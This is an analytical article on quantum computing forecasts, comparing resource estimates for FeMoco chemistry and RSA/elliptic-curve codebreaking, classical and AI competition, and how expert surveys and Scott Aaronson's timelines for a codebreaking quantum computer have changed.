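The standard test case is FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum, sulphur and carbon atoms. It is the active part of nitrogenase, the enzyme that turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Researchers use two simplified models, FeMoco-54 and FeMoco-76, named after the number of electron orbitals they include.

The first estimate, in 2017, implied roughly 100 million physical qubits for FeMoco-54, according to *Quantum Simulation of Chemistry with Sublinear Scaling in Basis Size* (2018). *How to Build a Quantum Supercomputer* (2024) cites a later estimate of four million qubits and four days for the larger model. Low, King and colleagues made the next improvement in *Fast quantum simulation of electronic structure by spectrum amplification* (2025), which mainly saved time. *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation*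 (2026) gives the physical resources that method requires.

Estimates of the number of qubits needed fell sharply in 2026. In *A Denser Planar Surface Code*, Low, Huggins and colleagues (2026) packed idle logical qubits up to 4.5 times more densely on an ordinary grid, accepting a longer runtime. *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues, 2026) uses the same hardware assumptions as Alice & Bob's design for breaking RSA-2048.

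| Estimate | Model | Physical qubits | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, surface code | FeMoco-54 | about 100 million | – |
| 2020, surface code | FeMoco-76 | 4 million | 4 days |
| 2025, surface code | FeMoco-76 | 4.5 million | 8.6 hours |
| 2025, surface code | FeMoco-54 | 3.2 million | 2.7 hours |
| May 2026, compact surface code | FeMoco-54 | 89,000 | under a month |
| May 2026, faster version | FeMoco-54 | 1.1 million | 1.1 hours |
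| October 2026, cat qubits | FeMoco-54 | 6,808 | 23.6 hours |
| October 2026, cat qubits | FeMoco-76 | 7,462 | 3.3 days |

On a surface-code grid, the estimated number of qubits needed for FeMoco-54 fell about a thousandfold in nine years. The estimate for RSA-2048 fell by a similar factor over about 13 years.

Between 2019 and 2025, the Toffoli count for RSA-2048 doubled because Gidney accepted more gates in return for fewer qubits. The count for FeMoco-54 fell about 280-fold, from 95 billion to 341 million, because chemists found more compact ways to describe how electrons repel each other. Without compression, that description takes a table of 54^4, or about 8.5 million, numbers for 54 orbitals.

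Low and King's team also reduced the precision the machine needs by measuring the square root of the energy instead of the energy itself. Suppose the energy, measured from a suitable baseline, is 0.01, and a chemist wants it to within 0.0001. The square root is 0.1, and knowing it to within 0.0005 is enough. This tolerance is five times larger, so the phase measurement can be about five times shorter.

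By these estimates, useful chemistry should need a smaller machine than breaking RSA-2048. With cat qubits, the FeMoco-54 calculation takes less than a third of the qubits and a third of the time. But ordinary computers can now do this calculation.

### How classical methods caught up

Classical methods could handle FeMoco-54 by 2019, two years after the first quantum estimate. They could not handle FeMoco-76 until January 2026. Earlier classical calculations of its energy had been off by about 63 kilocalories per mole, and Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced the uncertainty to about 1.25 kilocalories per mole in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*.

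They realised that the ground state is fairly simple, but many other simple states have almost the same energy. They therefore began with 78,750 possible arrangements of the electrons, kept the 840 most promising, and ranked those with increasingly accurate methods. They then extrapolated to the exact energy in two independent ways, and the answers differed by about 0.6 kilocalories per mole.

The extrapolation has no formal error bound. Zhai and colleagues estimate that their most computationally demanding calculations would take 46 seconds on the Frontier supercomputer under ideal conditions, but 22.9 hours without extrapolation. The 2025 quantum design would take 8.6 hours. A quantum computer could therefore still be useful for checking the result. However, Kroell and colleagues now treat FeMoco as a benchmark for comparing designs rather than as evidence of a quantum advantage.

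AI methods also compete with quantum computers. Koh and colleagues cite a FeMoco calculation that took 1.75 hours on 1,280 computing nodes using QiankunNet, a neural-network method. In his December 2025 talk, Preskill called "Will AI eat quantum's lunch?" a nagging question. He thought a shortage of training data was holding AI back on the hardest materials. Quantum computers could supply some of that data, which would make them useful but also improve the AI methods they compete with.

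A quantum computer must also be cheaper than the alternative. Koh and colleagues compared costs for seven chemistry problems, assuming that a machine with millions of qubits would rent for $7,000 an hour. Reserving a 36-qubit machine costs that much today, so the assumption favors quantum computing. Classical computation was still cheaper for six of the problems. The comparison was inconclusive for the seventh, FeMoco-76, because the break-even price ranged from $721 to $12,114 an hour, depending on how the team extrapolated the classical cost.

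For one model of a ruthenium catalyst that could help turn carbon dioxide into useful chemicals, the quantum calculation would take 4.8 days and cost about $800,000, while the classical one would cost about $13. In October 2025, *Achieving Utility-Scale Applications through Full Stack Co-Design of Fault Tolerant Quantum Computers* had projected that a quantum computer would be faster for this family of catalysts, even allowing for imperfect starting guesses. Both results can be right, since a faster calculation can cost far more.

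These prices depend on the hardware. Koh and colleagues assumed a trapped-ion computer, which would take 33 hours for FeMoco-76. The 2025 superconducting design would be about four times faster. If that speedup held for every problem and the rental rate were the same, classical computation would still be cheaper for the same six problems, though only slightly for the largest catalyst model. An even faster design could reverse that result.

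A chemist also needs to calculate many energies to understand a reaction, whereas an attacker may need only one key. Calculating a hundred energies could take up to eight years with the 89,000-qubit design, but about five days with the 1.1-million-qubit version. The smallest machine able to run a chemistry benchmark is therefore probably too slow for practical chemistry.

### Why a quadratic speedup may never pay

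For search, optimisation and many statistical problems, the best general quantum method is Grover's algorithm or a relative of it. If an ordinary computer needs a trillion steps, a quantum computer needs about a million. No quantum algorithm can do better unless the problem has some structure to exploit.

*Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) calculated when this saving would make up for slow quantum gates. Suppose the quantum computer needs M steps of length t_Q and an ordinary processor needs M² steps of length t_C. They finish together when M = t_Q / t_C, after time t_Q² / t_C.

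The team allowed 170 microseconds for each Toffoli gate and considered a very simple step of 100 gates, which takes 17 milliseconds. An ordinary processor could do an equivalent step in about 33 nanoseconds, about 515,000 times faster. To break even, the quantum computer must therefore run a problem that takes it at least 515,000 steps, or 2.4 hours, and would take the ordinary processor 265 billion steps.

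But the classical work is usually easy to divide among many processors. Using 3,000 of them makes both the break-even size and the runtime at that size 3,000 times larger. The team also studied a real optimisation method, simulated annealing, on a problem with 512 variables. Each step needs about 2,600 Toffoli gates on a quantum computer but takes only 7 nanoseconds on an ordinary processor.

Quantum gates may be faster than the team assumed in 2020. Google's 2026 design for breaking elliptic curves allows 15 microseconds per Toffoli gate, which shortens the break-even times by a factor of about 130:

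| Task and competitor | Quantum steps to break even at 170 µs per gate | Runtime at 170 µs | Runtime at 15 µs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-gate step, one processor | 515,000 | 2.4 hours | 68 seconds |
| 100-gate step, 3,000 processors | 1.5 billion | 10 months | 2.4 days |
| Simulated annealing, one processor | 63 million | 320 days | 2.5 days |
| Simulated annealing, 3,000 processors | 190 billion | 2,600 years | 21 years |

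The faster gates make the simplest example look feasible, but few useful calculations have such simple steps. And 3,000 processors is a small number, since a quantum computer might need thousands just to decode errors. Even with the faster gates, simulated annealing would take almost 7,000 years to break even against a million processors. Trapped ions would take much longer, because gates that are 100 times slower make the break-even time 10,000 times longer.

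If the speedup were larger, with the ordinary computer needing M⁴ steps instead of M², the quantum computer would overtake 3,000 processors on the 100-gate example in about 20 seconds, even with the slower gates.

Studies of particular applications have reached similar conclusions. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) found that ordinary hardware is still faster and cheaper for mining. In finance, *Quantum algorithm for credit valuation adjustments* (2021) reported somewhat less pessimistic results because of more efficient circuits, but also concluded that a quantum advantage was unlikely on an early fault-tolerant machine.

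The uses proposed for quantum computers in machine learning often lack even a quadratic speedup. Aaronson wrote that when he asks promoters where the speedup would come from, other than Grover's algorithm, they often "babble incoherently". He also criticised the company IonQ for telling governments that quantum computers, unlike AI, would not hallucinate. He knows of no quantum algorithm that would help with hallucination.

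Running such an algorithm doesn't show that it is useful. Quantum.world's *The Daily* (2026) reports that in November Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase published results from running optimisation and linear-equation algorithms on error-corrected qubits. The largest optimisation run used 12 logical qubits, which can represent only 4,096 possible answers, few enough for a laptop to check them all almost instantly.

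### Claims of advantage in 2025 and 2026

The strongest experimental claims concern the second use in the ranking, simulating change over time. In his December 2025 talk, Preskill described simulations on Quantinuum and Google machines of electrons moving on a 6-by-6 grid, a simplified model of materials that superconduct at relatively high temperatures. Classical computers are far from being able to simulate a grid of that size exactly. Some runs used more than 4,000 two-qubit gates and gave results that disagreed with approximate classical methods. The company Phasecraft argued that the quantum results were more trustworthy. The disagreement alone doesn't show which results are right, since both sides used approximations and the quantum machine had no error correction.

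Google claimed a result closer to practical use. Its team measured a quantity very sensitive to interference among many qubits, whose value another quantum computer could check. The team suggested that the method might help chemists work out the structure of molecules from nuclear magnetic resonance data. But Preskill thought that machines without error correction still had limited commercial value.

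Such claims need time to be tested. Other researchers matched the IBM and University of Chicago calculation on ordinary computers within a few months. Koh and colleagues point out that a claim of advantage must hold against every classical method, so one good classical method is enough to defeat it.

### Later dates for benefits, earlier dates for codebreaking

Aaronson sees codebreaking as a more urgent concern than the benefits of quantum computing. In 2024 he told the security officials to worry about codebreaking now and have a plan, and by April 2026, in *Will you heed my warnings NOW?*, he considered it his moral duty to sound the alarm. But in December 2025 he expected that even modest gains in optimisation and machine learning would probably take a while to matter in practice.

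The two dates would be inconsistent if they were forecasts of the same machine. Google's compact circuit for breaking ECC-256 needs 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the 2025 circuit for FeMoco-54 needs 1,137 logical qubits and 341 million Toffoli gates. A forecaster who expects hardware that can run the ECC-256 circuit in 2029 can't reasonably expect to wait until 2040 for hardware that can run the FeMoco-54 circuit.

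Part of the difference is still justified, because a commercial benefit requires more than a working machine. If there is a 10% chance of suitable hardware by 2030, and a 30% chance that such hardware would do some job more cheaply than ordinary computers by then, the probability of a commercial benefit by 2030 is only 3%. Codebreaking faces no such competition unless someone finds a fast attack that runs on ordinary computers, and that attack would itself break the cryptography.

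Preparing is worthwhile when the probability of the event, multiplied by the money at stake, exceeds the cost of preparing. If preparing for codebreaking costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $20 million, it is worthwhile at any probability of codebreaking above 5%. If preparing to use quantum chemistry also costs $1 million but would bring in only $2 million, the probability of that benefit must be above 50%. With a 10% chance of codebreaking and a 3% chance of a benefit from chemistry, an organisation should replace its cryptography and wait on the chemistry, without needing to change its forecast of either date.

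Aaronson seems to separate forecasting from assessing risk. Quantum Formalism reports in *What a US Marines Commander Has in Common with Today’s Cybersecurity Executives* that Aaronson accepted in his April post that experts who thought a codebreaking machine possible around 2029 might be too optimistic. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) makes the distinction more explicitly, leaving the forecasting to others and describing his own job as assessing risk for the people who rely on him.

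Someone who sees only a 10% chance of a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) by 2029 may still be right to prepare for one. But readers can easily mistake "prepare for 2029" for a prediction that a CRQC will probably exist by then, and they will count the warning as a failed forecast if there is none by 2030.

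## How have expert surveys and official assessments changed since 2015?

In the longest-running survey of quantum computing experts, respondents estimate how likely it is that a machine able to break RSA-2048 within a day will exist in ten years. The average estimate rose from 10–27% in 2022 to 28–49% in the edition published in March 2026. Most official bodies have avoided giving probabilities, and the best-known government dates are deadlines for replacing cryptography, not forecasts of when a codebreaking machine will exist. Few of the forecasts made since 2015 have reached their target dates.

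### The first dated odds

In a note based on a talk, the mathematician Michele Mosca (2015) of the University of Waterloo estimated a one-in-seven chance that someone would break RSA-2048 by 2026, and a one-in-two chance by 2031. These were only his own estimates, but few others at the time gave probabilities for a specific event by specific dates. Since nobody has broken RSA-2048 so far, his estimates imply a chance of (1/2 − 1/7) ÷ (6/7), or 5 in 12, that someone will by 2031.

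In *Quantum Computing: Progress and Prospects* (2019), a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine was more cautious. It said it would be "highly unexpected" for anyone to build a machine able to compromise RSA-2048 within the next decade, but gave no numerical estimate. It still urged governments and companies to start replacing vulnerable cryptography, because the replacement could also take more than a decade.

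In November 2019 Mosca and his colleague Marco Piani published their first survey, of 22 experts. Sevilla and Riedel (2020) report in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* that 22.7% of the experts thought RSA-2048 was likely to be broken by 2030, and 50% thought it was likely by 2035. These percentages are shares of experts, not probabilities. If half the experts had put the probability at 80% and the other half at 5%, half would have called the event likely, but the average probability would have been 42.5%.

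The committee's and the survey's findings conflict less than they seem to. A committee has to agree on one wording, which barely reflects the views of a minority who expect an early machine, while in a survey the same minority raises the average probability.

RAND, a US research organisation, consulted its own group of experts for an April 2020 report. Their average date for a CRQC was 2033, according to Quantum Zeitgeist. Some answered "never", which cannot be averaged with dates, so the average depends on how RAND weighted those answers.

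### How the survey produces a range

Mosca and Piani have repeated their survey every year for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation that studies risks to the financial industry. Their main question has always been how likely it is that, within 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years, someone will build a machine that can factor a 2048-bit number in under a day.

Experts answer by choosing one of seven bands. The middle band, "about 50%", covers everything from 30% to 70%, so the authors average the answers twice, once using the lower edge of each band and once using the upper edge. Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, list the edges and the number of experts who chose each band, as do the reports for 2022 and 2023. For the ten-year question the answers were:

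| Band | Low reading | High reading | Experts, 2022 | Experts, 2023 | Experts, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 1% | 0% | 1% | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| under 5% | 1% | 5% | 13 | 12 | 11 |
| under 30% | 5% | 30% | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| about 50% | 30% | 70% | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| over 70% | 70% | 95% | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| over 95% | 95% | 99% | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| over 99% | 99% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For 2024, the low readings of the 32 answers average 19% (596 percentage points divided by 32), and the high readings average 34% (1,102 divided by 32).

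The range of 19% to 34% therefore reflects the width of the bands and greatly understates how much the experts disagree. In 2024, four of them gave a CRQC less than a 1% chance of arriving within ten years, and two gave it more than 95%. One expert wrote that the odds were "near-zero" within ten years and "exactly zero" within five.

Wide bands suit the survey's purpose because, for a company managing a severe risk, the difference between 1% and 5% matters more than the difference between 30% and 35%. But they make the averages unstable, because an expert whose real estimate is 30% could reasonably choose either "under 30%" or "about 50%". In 2024 the experts could also give exact estimates, but only 12 of the 32 did.

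### The series since 2019

| Edition | Published | Experts | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | November 2019 | 22 | – | – | – |
| 2020 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2021 | – | 47 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | December 2022 | 40 | 1–6% | 10–27% | 31–55% |
| 2023 | January 2024 | 37 | 4–11% | 17–31% | 33–54% |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 32 | 5–14% | 19–34% | 39–62% |
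| 2025 | March 2026 | 26 | – | 28–49% | 51–70% |

The 2025 numbers come from Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*. Some of the others were calculated from the published counts using the same method. A dash marks a figure missing from that edition's summary.

The ten-year estimate has risen in every edition since 2022, partly because each edition's ten-year window ends later than the last. The estimate for a fixed date has changed less, and may even have fallen over the whole series. Mosca and Piani acknowledge that the panels of 2019 to 2021 gave higher probabilities for the mid-2030s than the 2025 panel did, according to *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025: Record Predictions, But Can the Survey Keep Up?* (Ivezic, 2026), a review of the new edition by the head of a quantum consultancy. Mosca and Piani attribute the dip in 2022 and 2023 to tighter venture capital and research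 programmes that paused during the pandemic.

In 2023 one of the surveyed experts, the Saarland University physicist Frank Wilhelm-Mauch, wrote that the field was "slightly behind schedule" because no logical qubit had yet outperformed its physical qubits. A Google logical qubit did so in 2024. In the survey's 2025 edition, respondents cited Google's result, rapid progress with neutral atoms, and Gidney's estimate that breaking RSA-2048 would take fewer than a million qubits.

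The same survey answers can give readers very different impressions, especially about the near future. In 2024, 18 of the 32 experts gave a CRQC less than a 1% chance within five years, yet the average was 5–14%. Three experts who chose "about 50%" or more account for half of the upper figure of 14%. *Assessing the Benefits and Risks of Quantum Computers* (2024) says the experts in the 2023 edition rated a CRQC within five years "extremely unlikely". Most of them did, but the average was 4–11%. The same review says the 2022 edition gave a 50% probability by 2037. More than half of that panel chose "about 50%" or higher, but 50% is near the top of the average range of 31–55%.

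The median answer to the ten-year question has risen more than the average. In 2023 the median among the 37 experts was in the 1% to 5% band, while in 2025 half the panel chose "about 50%" or higher.

### How much weight can the survey bear?

The panel has shrunk from 47 people to 26 in four years. Ivezic argues that in such a small group, two or three people changing bands could produce a headline. That is true of small movements, but not of the rise in the high reading from 34% to 49%. If three of the 26 experts had moved up from "under 30%" to "about 50%", the high reading would have risen by less than five points. (He also overstates the rise in the low reading, giving 14% for 2024 instead of 19%.)

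Changes in who answers could matter more. The number of experts who put the ten-year probability below 5% fell from 15 in 2024 to seven in 2025, while the panel shrank by six. If six people who chose the 1% to 5% band in 2024 had not replied the next year, and nobody else had changed their answer, the low reading would have risen from 19% to 23% and the high reading from 34% to 41%. Such departures alone could explain nearly half the rise.

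Mosca and Piani check for this by following people who answer every year. That group is also shrinking, from 20 in 2022 to 18 in 2023 and 14 in 2024. Its answers have been more consistent than the full panel's, and in 2023 they showed less of the apparent delay. This check has limits, though. One long-standing member said they had deliberately given about the same probabilities every year since 2019, which moves their expected date back a year with each survey.

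The panel is not a random sample of experts either. It is drawn from a list of more than a hundred people, and some of those invited decline for lack of time or because their employer forbids it. In 2025, nine respondents worked in North America, 12 in Europe and none in China. Many build quantum computers for a living, and a growing number of the academics also have roles in companies. These jobs give them knowledge outsiders lack, but also reasons to believe their work will succeed.

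The authors have a commercial interest too. Mosca runs evolutionQ, where Piani also works, and the company sells products and services that protect against quantum attacks, so earlier forecasts help its business. They disclose this conflict in the reports. Anyone can recalculate the averages from the published counts, and in 2023 the authors reported that some experts had grown more pessimistic, which did not help their company. The conflict is more likely to affect the choice of experts and the advice based on the numbers, such as the repeated warning that many organisations may already face "an intolerable level of risk".

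Ivezic's main complaint is that the experts answered before the Pinnacle design appeared in February 2026 and before the two estimates for ECC-256 in March, which made the 2025 edition out of date almost as soon as it came out. But none of the three designs, in its best-known version, meets the survey's condition, because two of them attack elliptic curves and Pinnacle would take a month to break RSA-2048.

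The exact wording of the question is the larger problem. Even Gidney's 2025 machine, which needs about five days, would not count unless its owner ran several in parallel. A machine that breaks one RSA key a week, or breaks only ECC-256, would not count either, even if a government were already using it to read other people's messages. If the experts answered the question as written, the survey's probabilities are therefore likely to be too low for anyone who relies on elliptic curves.

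Other forecasters also rely on the survey. *Quantum Horizon* combined expert surveys with a model of hardware growth and in June 2026 estimated the probability of a machine that can break Bitcoin's elliptic curve at about one in six by 2035, 30% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The 2035 estimate depends heavily on the surveys, falling to 8% if they get a quarter of the weight and rising to 24% if they get three quarters. Extending that pattern to zero weight, the hardware model alone would give almost no chance by 2035. The one-in-six figure therefore mostly reflects the experts' opinion, counted at half weight, and adds little independent support for it.

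### Government forecasts and government deadlines

The US government's 2035 date is a target for protecting its systems against quantum attacks, though people often treat it as a forecast of when a CRQC will exist. National Security Memorandum 10 of May 2022 directs agencies to remove "as much of the quantum risk as is feasible" by 2035. According to *Are Enterprises Ready for Quantum-Safe Cybersecurity?* (2025), the National Security Agency aims for its own systems to be mostly quantum-safe by around the same year. A government that expected a CRQC in 2035 would want to finish years earlier, because an attacker can record messages now and decrypt them later.

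A deadline can also move for reasons unrelated to a forecast, such as when replaccements are approved. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) reports that the US brought the date for its most important systems forward to 2030 less than six months after approving its first post-quantum standards in August 2024. The US made this change before Gidney published his lower estimate for RSA-2048.

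Actual forecasts from official or semi-official bodies are rarer, and they differ widely:

- **Germany.** The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) expects a CRQC within 15 years, or possibly within ten if qLDPC codes keep improving, according to Ivezic's review of April 2026. It attaches no probability. For high-security systems, the BSI has also told planners to assume a CRQC in the early 2030s, but it describes this as a benchmark for assessing risk and not as a forecast.
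- **United States.** MITRE (2025), a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the government, extended a trend in hardware performance and concluded in January 2025 that a machine able to break RSA-2048 was roughly three decades away.
- **United Kingdom.** The National Cyber Security Centre's date of 2035 is a deadline for completing the replacement. A study for NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, estimates that "commercially relevant" quantum computers will start to appear in the early 2030s. That is a forecast, but of useful machines rather than codebreaking ones.

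*Are Enterprises Ready for Quantum-Safe Cybersecurity?* notes that the European standards body ETSI often mentions "10–15 years". Readers can check an estimate like this only if they know when it was made. If a body repeats it every year, the predicted date moves a year later each time, and the forecast is never proved wrong.

### What can be scored by December 2026

| Forecast | Made | Event | Stated likelihood | Result by December 2026 |
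|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosca | 2015 | RSA-2048 broken by 2026 | 1 in 7 | did not happen |
| Mosca | 2015 | RSA-2048 broken by 2031 | 1 in 2 | open |
| National Academies | 2019 | machine able to break RSA-2048 within a decade | "highly unexpected" | open until 2029 |
| First expert survey | November 2019 | RSA-2048 broken by 2035 | half the experts thought it likely | open |
| 305 security professionals | December 2019 | quantum computers crack current encryption within five years | 73% expected it | did not happen |
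| Nearly 125 security professionals | early 2020 | states use quantum computers in attacks within two years | 54% expected it | no sign of it |
| RAND's experts | 2020 | CRQC | average date 2033 | open |
| Expert survey, 2022 edition | December 2022 | RSA-2048 broken within a day, by the end of 2027 | 1–6% | open |
| Expert survey, 2025 edition | March 2026 | the same, within ten years | 28–49% | open |
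| *Quantum Horizon* | June 2026 | Bitcoin's elliptic curve broken by 2035 | about 1 in 6 | open |

The clearest failed forecasts come from two surveys of people who work in computer security, not quantum computing, both covered by Inside Quantum Technology. *73% of Cybersecurity Professionals Expect Quantum Computing to Crack Today's Encryption* (2019) reports the first, and also mentions that experts in the field thought machines that could do this were at least ten years away. *Survey Probes Security Professionals' Perceptions about Impact of Quantum Computers* reports the second, which was conducted by Quantum Xchange, a company that sells quantum-safe security. A state could in principle have attacked in secret, but the best public machine of early 2020 had about 50 qubits and no working error correction.

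Mosca's first forecast is harder to judge. He gave a one-in-seven chance that RSA-2048 would be broken by 2026, and it wasn't. That outcome only slightly favors a forecast of 1% over his, since the two forecasts imply chances of 99% and 86% that it would not be broken. But no existing machine comes close to breaking RSA-2048, which suggests more strongly that one in seven was too high.

His second forecast also looks high compared with his own survey. The remaining chance for 2031 is 5 in 12, or about 42%, whereas interpolating between the 2024 panel's five- and ten-year answers gives 11–22% for the same date.

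None of the survey's ten-year estimates can be judged before 2029, when the first one comes due. Even then, they will provide few separate tests, because the experts in every edition are forecasting the same event. If a CRQC appears in 2033, for example, every panel's estimate for 2035 will look better. Secrecy could also delay judgment, because the experts are estimating whether anyone will build the machine, even in secret. Most of the 22 experts who commented on covert research in the 2025 edition thought it could shift the timeline by two years or more.

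Forecasts of smaller steps can be checked sooner. In 2022 one respondent predicted that error correction would reduce errors in quantum memory within five years, on several kinds of hardware, and that large computations would probably remain out of reach for ten years. The first part came true within four years. Mosca and Piani also asked the whole panel when a milestone of this kind would arrive, but they let each expert choose their own, so nobody can score the answers as a group.

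## Why did Scott Aaronson move from "not imminent" to "plausibly imminent"?

A survey's average can rise because experts changed their minds, because different experts answered, or because time passed. Only the first and third can explain a change in a single person's forecast. Scott Aaronson, who has blogged about quantum computing since 2005, wrote in December 2025 that people kept asking why he had told them a decade earlier that scalable quantum computing wasn't imminent but now said it plausibly was. A friend of his parodied the question as asking him to explain why he said he was 35 ten years ago and now says he's 45.

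The joke implies that his forecast stayed the same while the date came closer. His posts show that this is only partly true.

### What he said, and when

Aaronson almost never gives probabilities, so the best guide to his position around 2015 is how he described it later. In his September 2024 talk, he recalled telling people that someone might eventually need to start thinking about replacing RSA. He said that, for all anyone knew then, a practical machine could have been 200 years away.

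Aaronson's shorter-term forecasts were about smaller steps. *When Will We Have Quantum Computers?* (Airhart, 2017) reported that he believed a quantum computer might outperform a conventional one at some task within a few years. Google announced such a result in 2019, though Kalai disputes it. In December 2023, after an error-correction experiment with neutral atoms, Aaronson wrote in *Staggering toward quantum fault-tolerance* (2023) that the result exceeded what he had expected that year and moved his timelines forward.

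| Date | Event | By when | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | a quantum computer outperforms a conventional one at some task | "next few years" | it may happen |
| April 2024 | hundreds of fault-tolerant qubits running millions of gates | 2034 | a surprise if it proved impossible |
| September 2024 | useful fault-tolerant quantum computers | 2034 | will happen unless something surprising stops it |
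| November 2025 | Shor's algorithm on a fault-tolerant machine | November 2028 | "a live possibility" |
| Early April 2026 | a CRQC | 2029 or 2030 | he can't rule it out |
| Late April 2026 | a machine able to break deployed cryptography | about 2029 | others tell him it "ought to be possible" |

Aaronson made the April 2024 forecast in *And yet quantum computing continues to progress*. A machine with hundreds of logical qubits and a few million gates would be too small to break ECC-256. Only the two April 2026 forecasts are about codebreaking.

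Aaronson got the last one from specialists in hardware and error correction, whose judgement on those topics he trusts more than his own. He added that they might be overoptimistic and that he was "not a timing guy". Three weeks earlier, when asked under his post *Before we start on quantum* whether quantum computers would break the internet by 2030, he had answered, "I don't know and neither does anyone else."

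### How "a live possibility" became a prediction

Aaronson's most widely repeated sentence on the subject came in November 2025, when he wrote that, given the "staggering" rate of hardware progress, a fault-tolerant quantum computer might be running Shor's algorithm before the next US presidential election. He did not say how large a number it would factor. When a reader asked whether he meant that encryption would be broken, he replied that factoring 15 would count. When another asked for the error rate, the number of logical qubits and the number to be factored, he declined to guess, except to say that the numbers factored would include 15.

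The clarification changes the forecast enormously, because the circuit for factoring 15 has two Toffoli gates and breaking ECC-256 takes tens of millions. Aaronson gave the clarification only in the comments, and few people who quoted him included it. MEXC's *Bitcoin Quantum Threat* (2025), an article on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, quoted the sentence correctly under a headline that included the words "Top Expert Predicts Breakthrough". It also described him as bringing forward the timeline for a CRQC. Other cryptocurrency sites said the sentence referred to breaking the encryption behind Bitcoin. Even Kalai, who had no wish to exaggerate progress, reported on his blog that Aaronson gave the event "a good chance".

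Coverage of Aaronson's April 2026 post dropped a qualification in a similar way. Aaronson had written that some hardware experts thought a CRQC ought to be possible by around 2029. Ivezic (2026) called a CRQC by 2029 plausible in the headline of *Aaronson Warns*, but wrote in the summary that hardware experts "now expect" one by around then.

Some of the distortion comes from how Aaronson handles uncertainty. In the comments on his early April post, he argued that humility calls for late estimates for useful applications and early estimates for codebreaking. That is sensible advice for people who need to protect data, but it means that his statements about codebreaking are not his best guesses of the date. Readers who treat them that way will expect a quantum computer that can break codes too soon.

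### Did he change his mind, or did time pass?

Suppose that in 2015 a forecaster was certain a CRQC would arrive between 2015 and 2055, and thought every year equally likely. The probability of one arriving within ten years was then 10/40, or 25%. By 2025 none had arrived, so 30 possible years remained and the ten-year probability was 10/30, or 33%. It rose by eight points even though the forecaster had learned only that nobody had built a CRQC yet.

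The size of this effect depends on how the forecaster spreads the probability over the years:

| Belief held in 2015 | Within ten years, asked in 2015 | Within ten years, asked in 2025 | By 2030, asked in 2015 | By 2030, asked in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any year from 2015 to 2055 equally likely | 25% | 33% | 38% | 17% |
| Impossible before 2025, then any year to 2055 equally likely | 0% | 33% | 17% | 17% |
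| The same risk every year, 25% per decade | 25% | 25% | 35% | 13% |

The second belief fits the joke about turning 45. Someone who held it could have said "not imminent" in 2015 and "plausibly imminent" in 2025 without changing their mind. So Aaronson's defence makes sense, and his new wording does not prove that he reversed himself.

A better test is to ask about a fixed date, such as 2030. Waiting alone can never make arrival by 2030 more likely, because each year without a machine leaves less time for one to arrive. In the table, the probability for 2030 either falls or stays the same. If a forecaster's probability for a fixed date goes up, the forecaster must have learned something besides the fact that time has passed.

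In December 2025, Aaronson wrote that the year's results had led him to take more seriously what companies said they could build by 2028 or 2029. This was a change in his forecast, because the passage of time alone would not have made those fixed dates more likely to be met. When a reader accused him in November 2025 of having recently put the machine decades away, he denied it but said he had updated somewhat, because progress had been surprisingly fast and nothing had stopped it. His confidence in the theory hasn't changed. In July 2026, he wrote that it would be "shocking and revolutionary" if scalable quantum computing turned out to be impossible.

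### What he learned

In 2024, Aaronson based his argument mainly on two-qubit gate fidelity. When he entered the field in the late 1990s, a fidelity of 50% would have been impressive. Google's 2019 experiment reached about 99.5%, and the best results he had heard of by April 2024 were about 99.9%. He put the goal at 99.99%. The error rate had by then fallen 500-fold out of a necessary 5,000-fold, which is about three-quarters of the way on a logarithmic scale.

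Reducing errors 500-fold took about 26 years. At that pace, the last factor of ten would take about ten more years, which matches Aaronson's 2024 forecast of a decade. In autumn 2025, Oxford Ionics reported a gate with 99.99% fidelity, or a 0.01% error rate. Aaronson noted that nobody had achieved this in a programmable system with dozens of qubits. In systems of that size, progress looks steadier. The error rate fell from 0.5% on Google's 53-qubit machine in 2019 to 0.08% on the 98-qubit Helios in 2025. At the same pace, it would reach 0.01% in about 2032.

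Aaronson also lowered the fidelity he considered necessary. In 2024 he told security officials that error correction becomes a net gain at a fidelity of about 99.99%. In December 2025 he wrote that machines above 99.9% were already at or beyond the threshold for fault tolerance. The second figure is closer to what published designs need, since Gidney and Ekerå assumed 99.9% in 2019. Some of his optimism therefore came from relaxing an overly strict requirement rather than from better hardware.

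Aaronson gave falling resource estimates surprisingly little weight. In April 2024 he was thinking of machines with millions or hundreds of millions of physical qubits. Two years later he noted that the Caltech group's design for ECC-256 might need only 25,000, and guessed that this and Google's new circuit had brought a CRQC closer by "maybe a year". If the number of qubits in machines doubles every 1 to 2.5 years, needing 25,000 instead of a million saves 5 to 13 years. His guess makes sense only if he expected the number to grow much faster once error correction worked, or doubted that atomic machines would be ready as soon as superconducting ones.

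### The same test for the expert survey

The high reading of Mosca and Piani's ten-year question rose from 31% in 2023 to 49% in 2025, but the two editions cover different decades, ending in 2033 and 2035. We can estimate the 2023 panel's high reading for 2035 by drawing a straight line between its readings for ten years (31%) and 15 years (54%), which gives about 40% at 12 years.

If the experts assigned almost no probability to the first two years, the passage of time alone would have raised their ten-year figure from 31% to about 40%. If they assigned those years a proportional share of their five-year estimate, it would have raised the figure to only 37%. The passage of time therefore explains six to nine of the 18 points, leaving nine to 12 unexplained.

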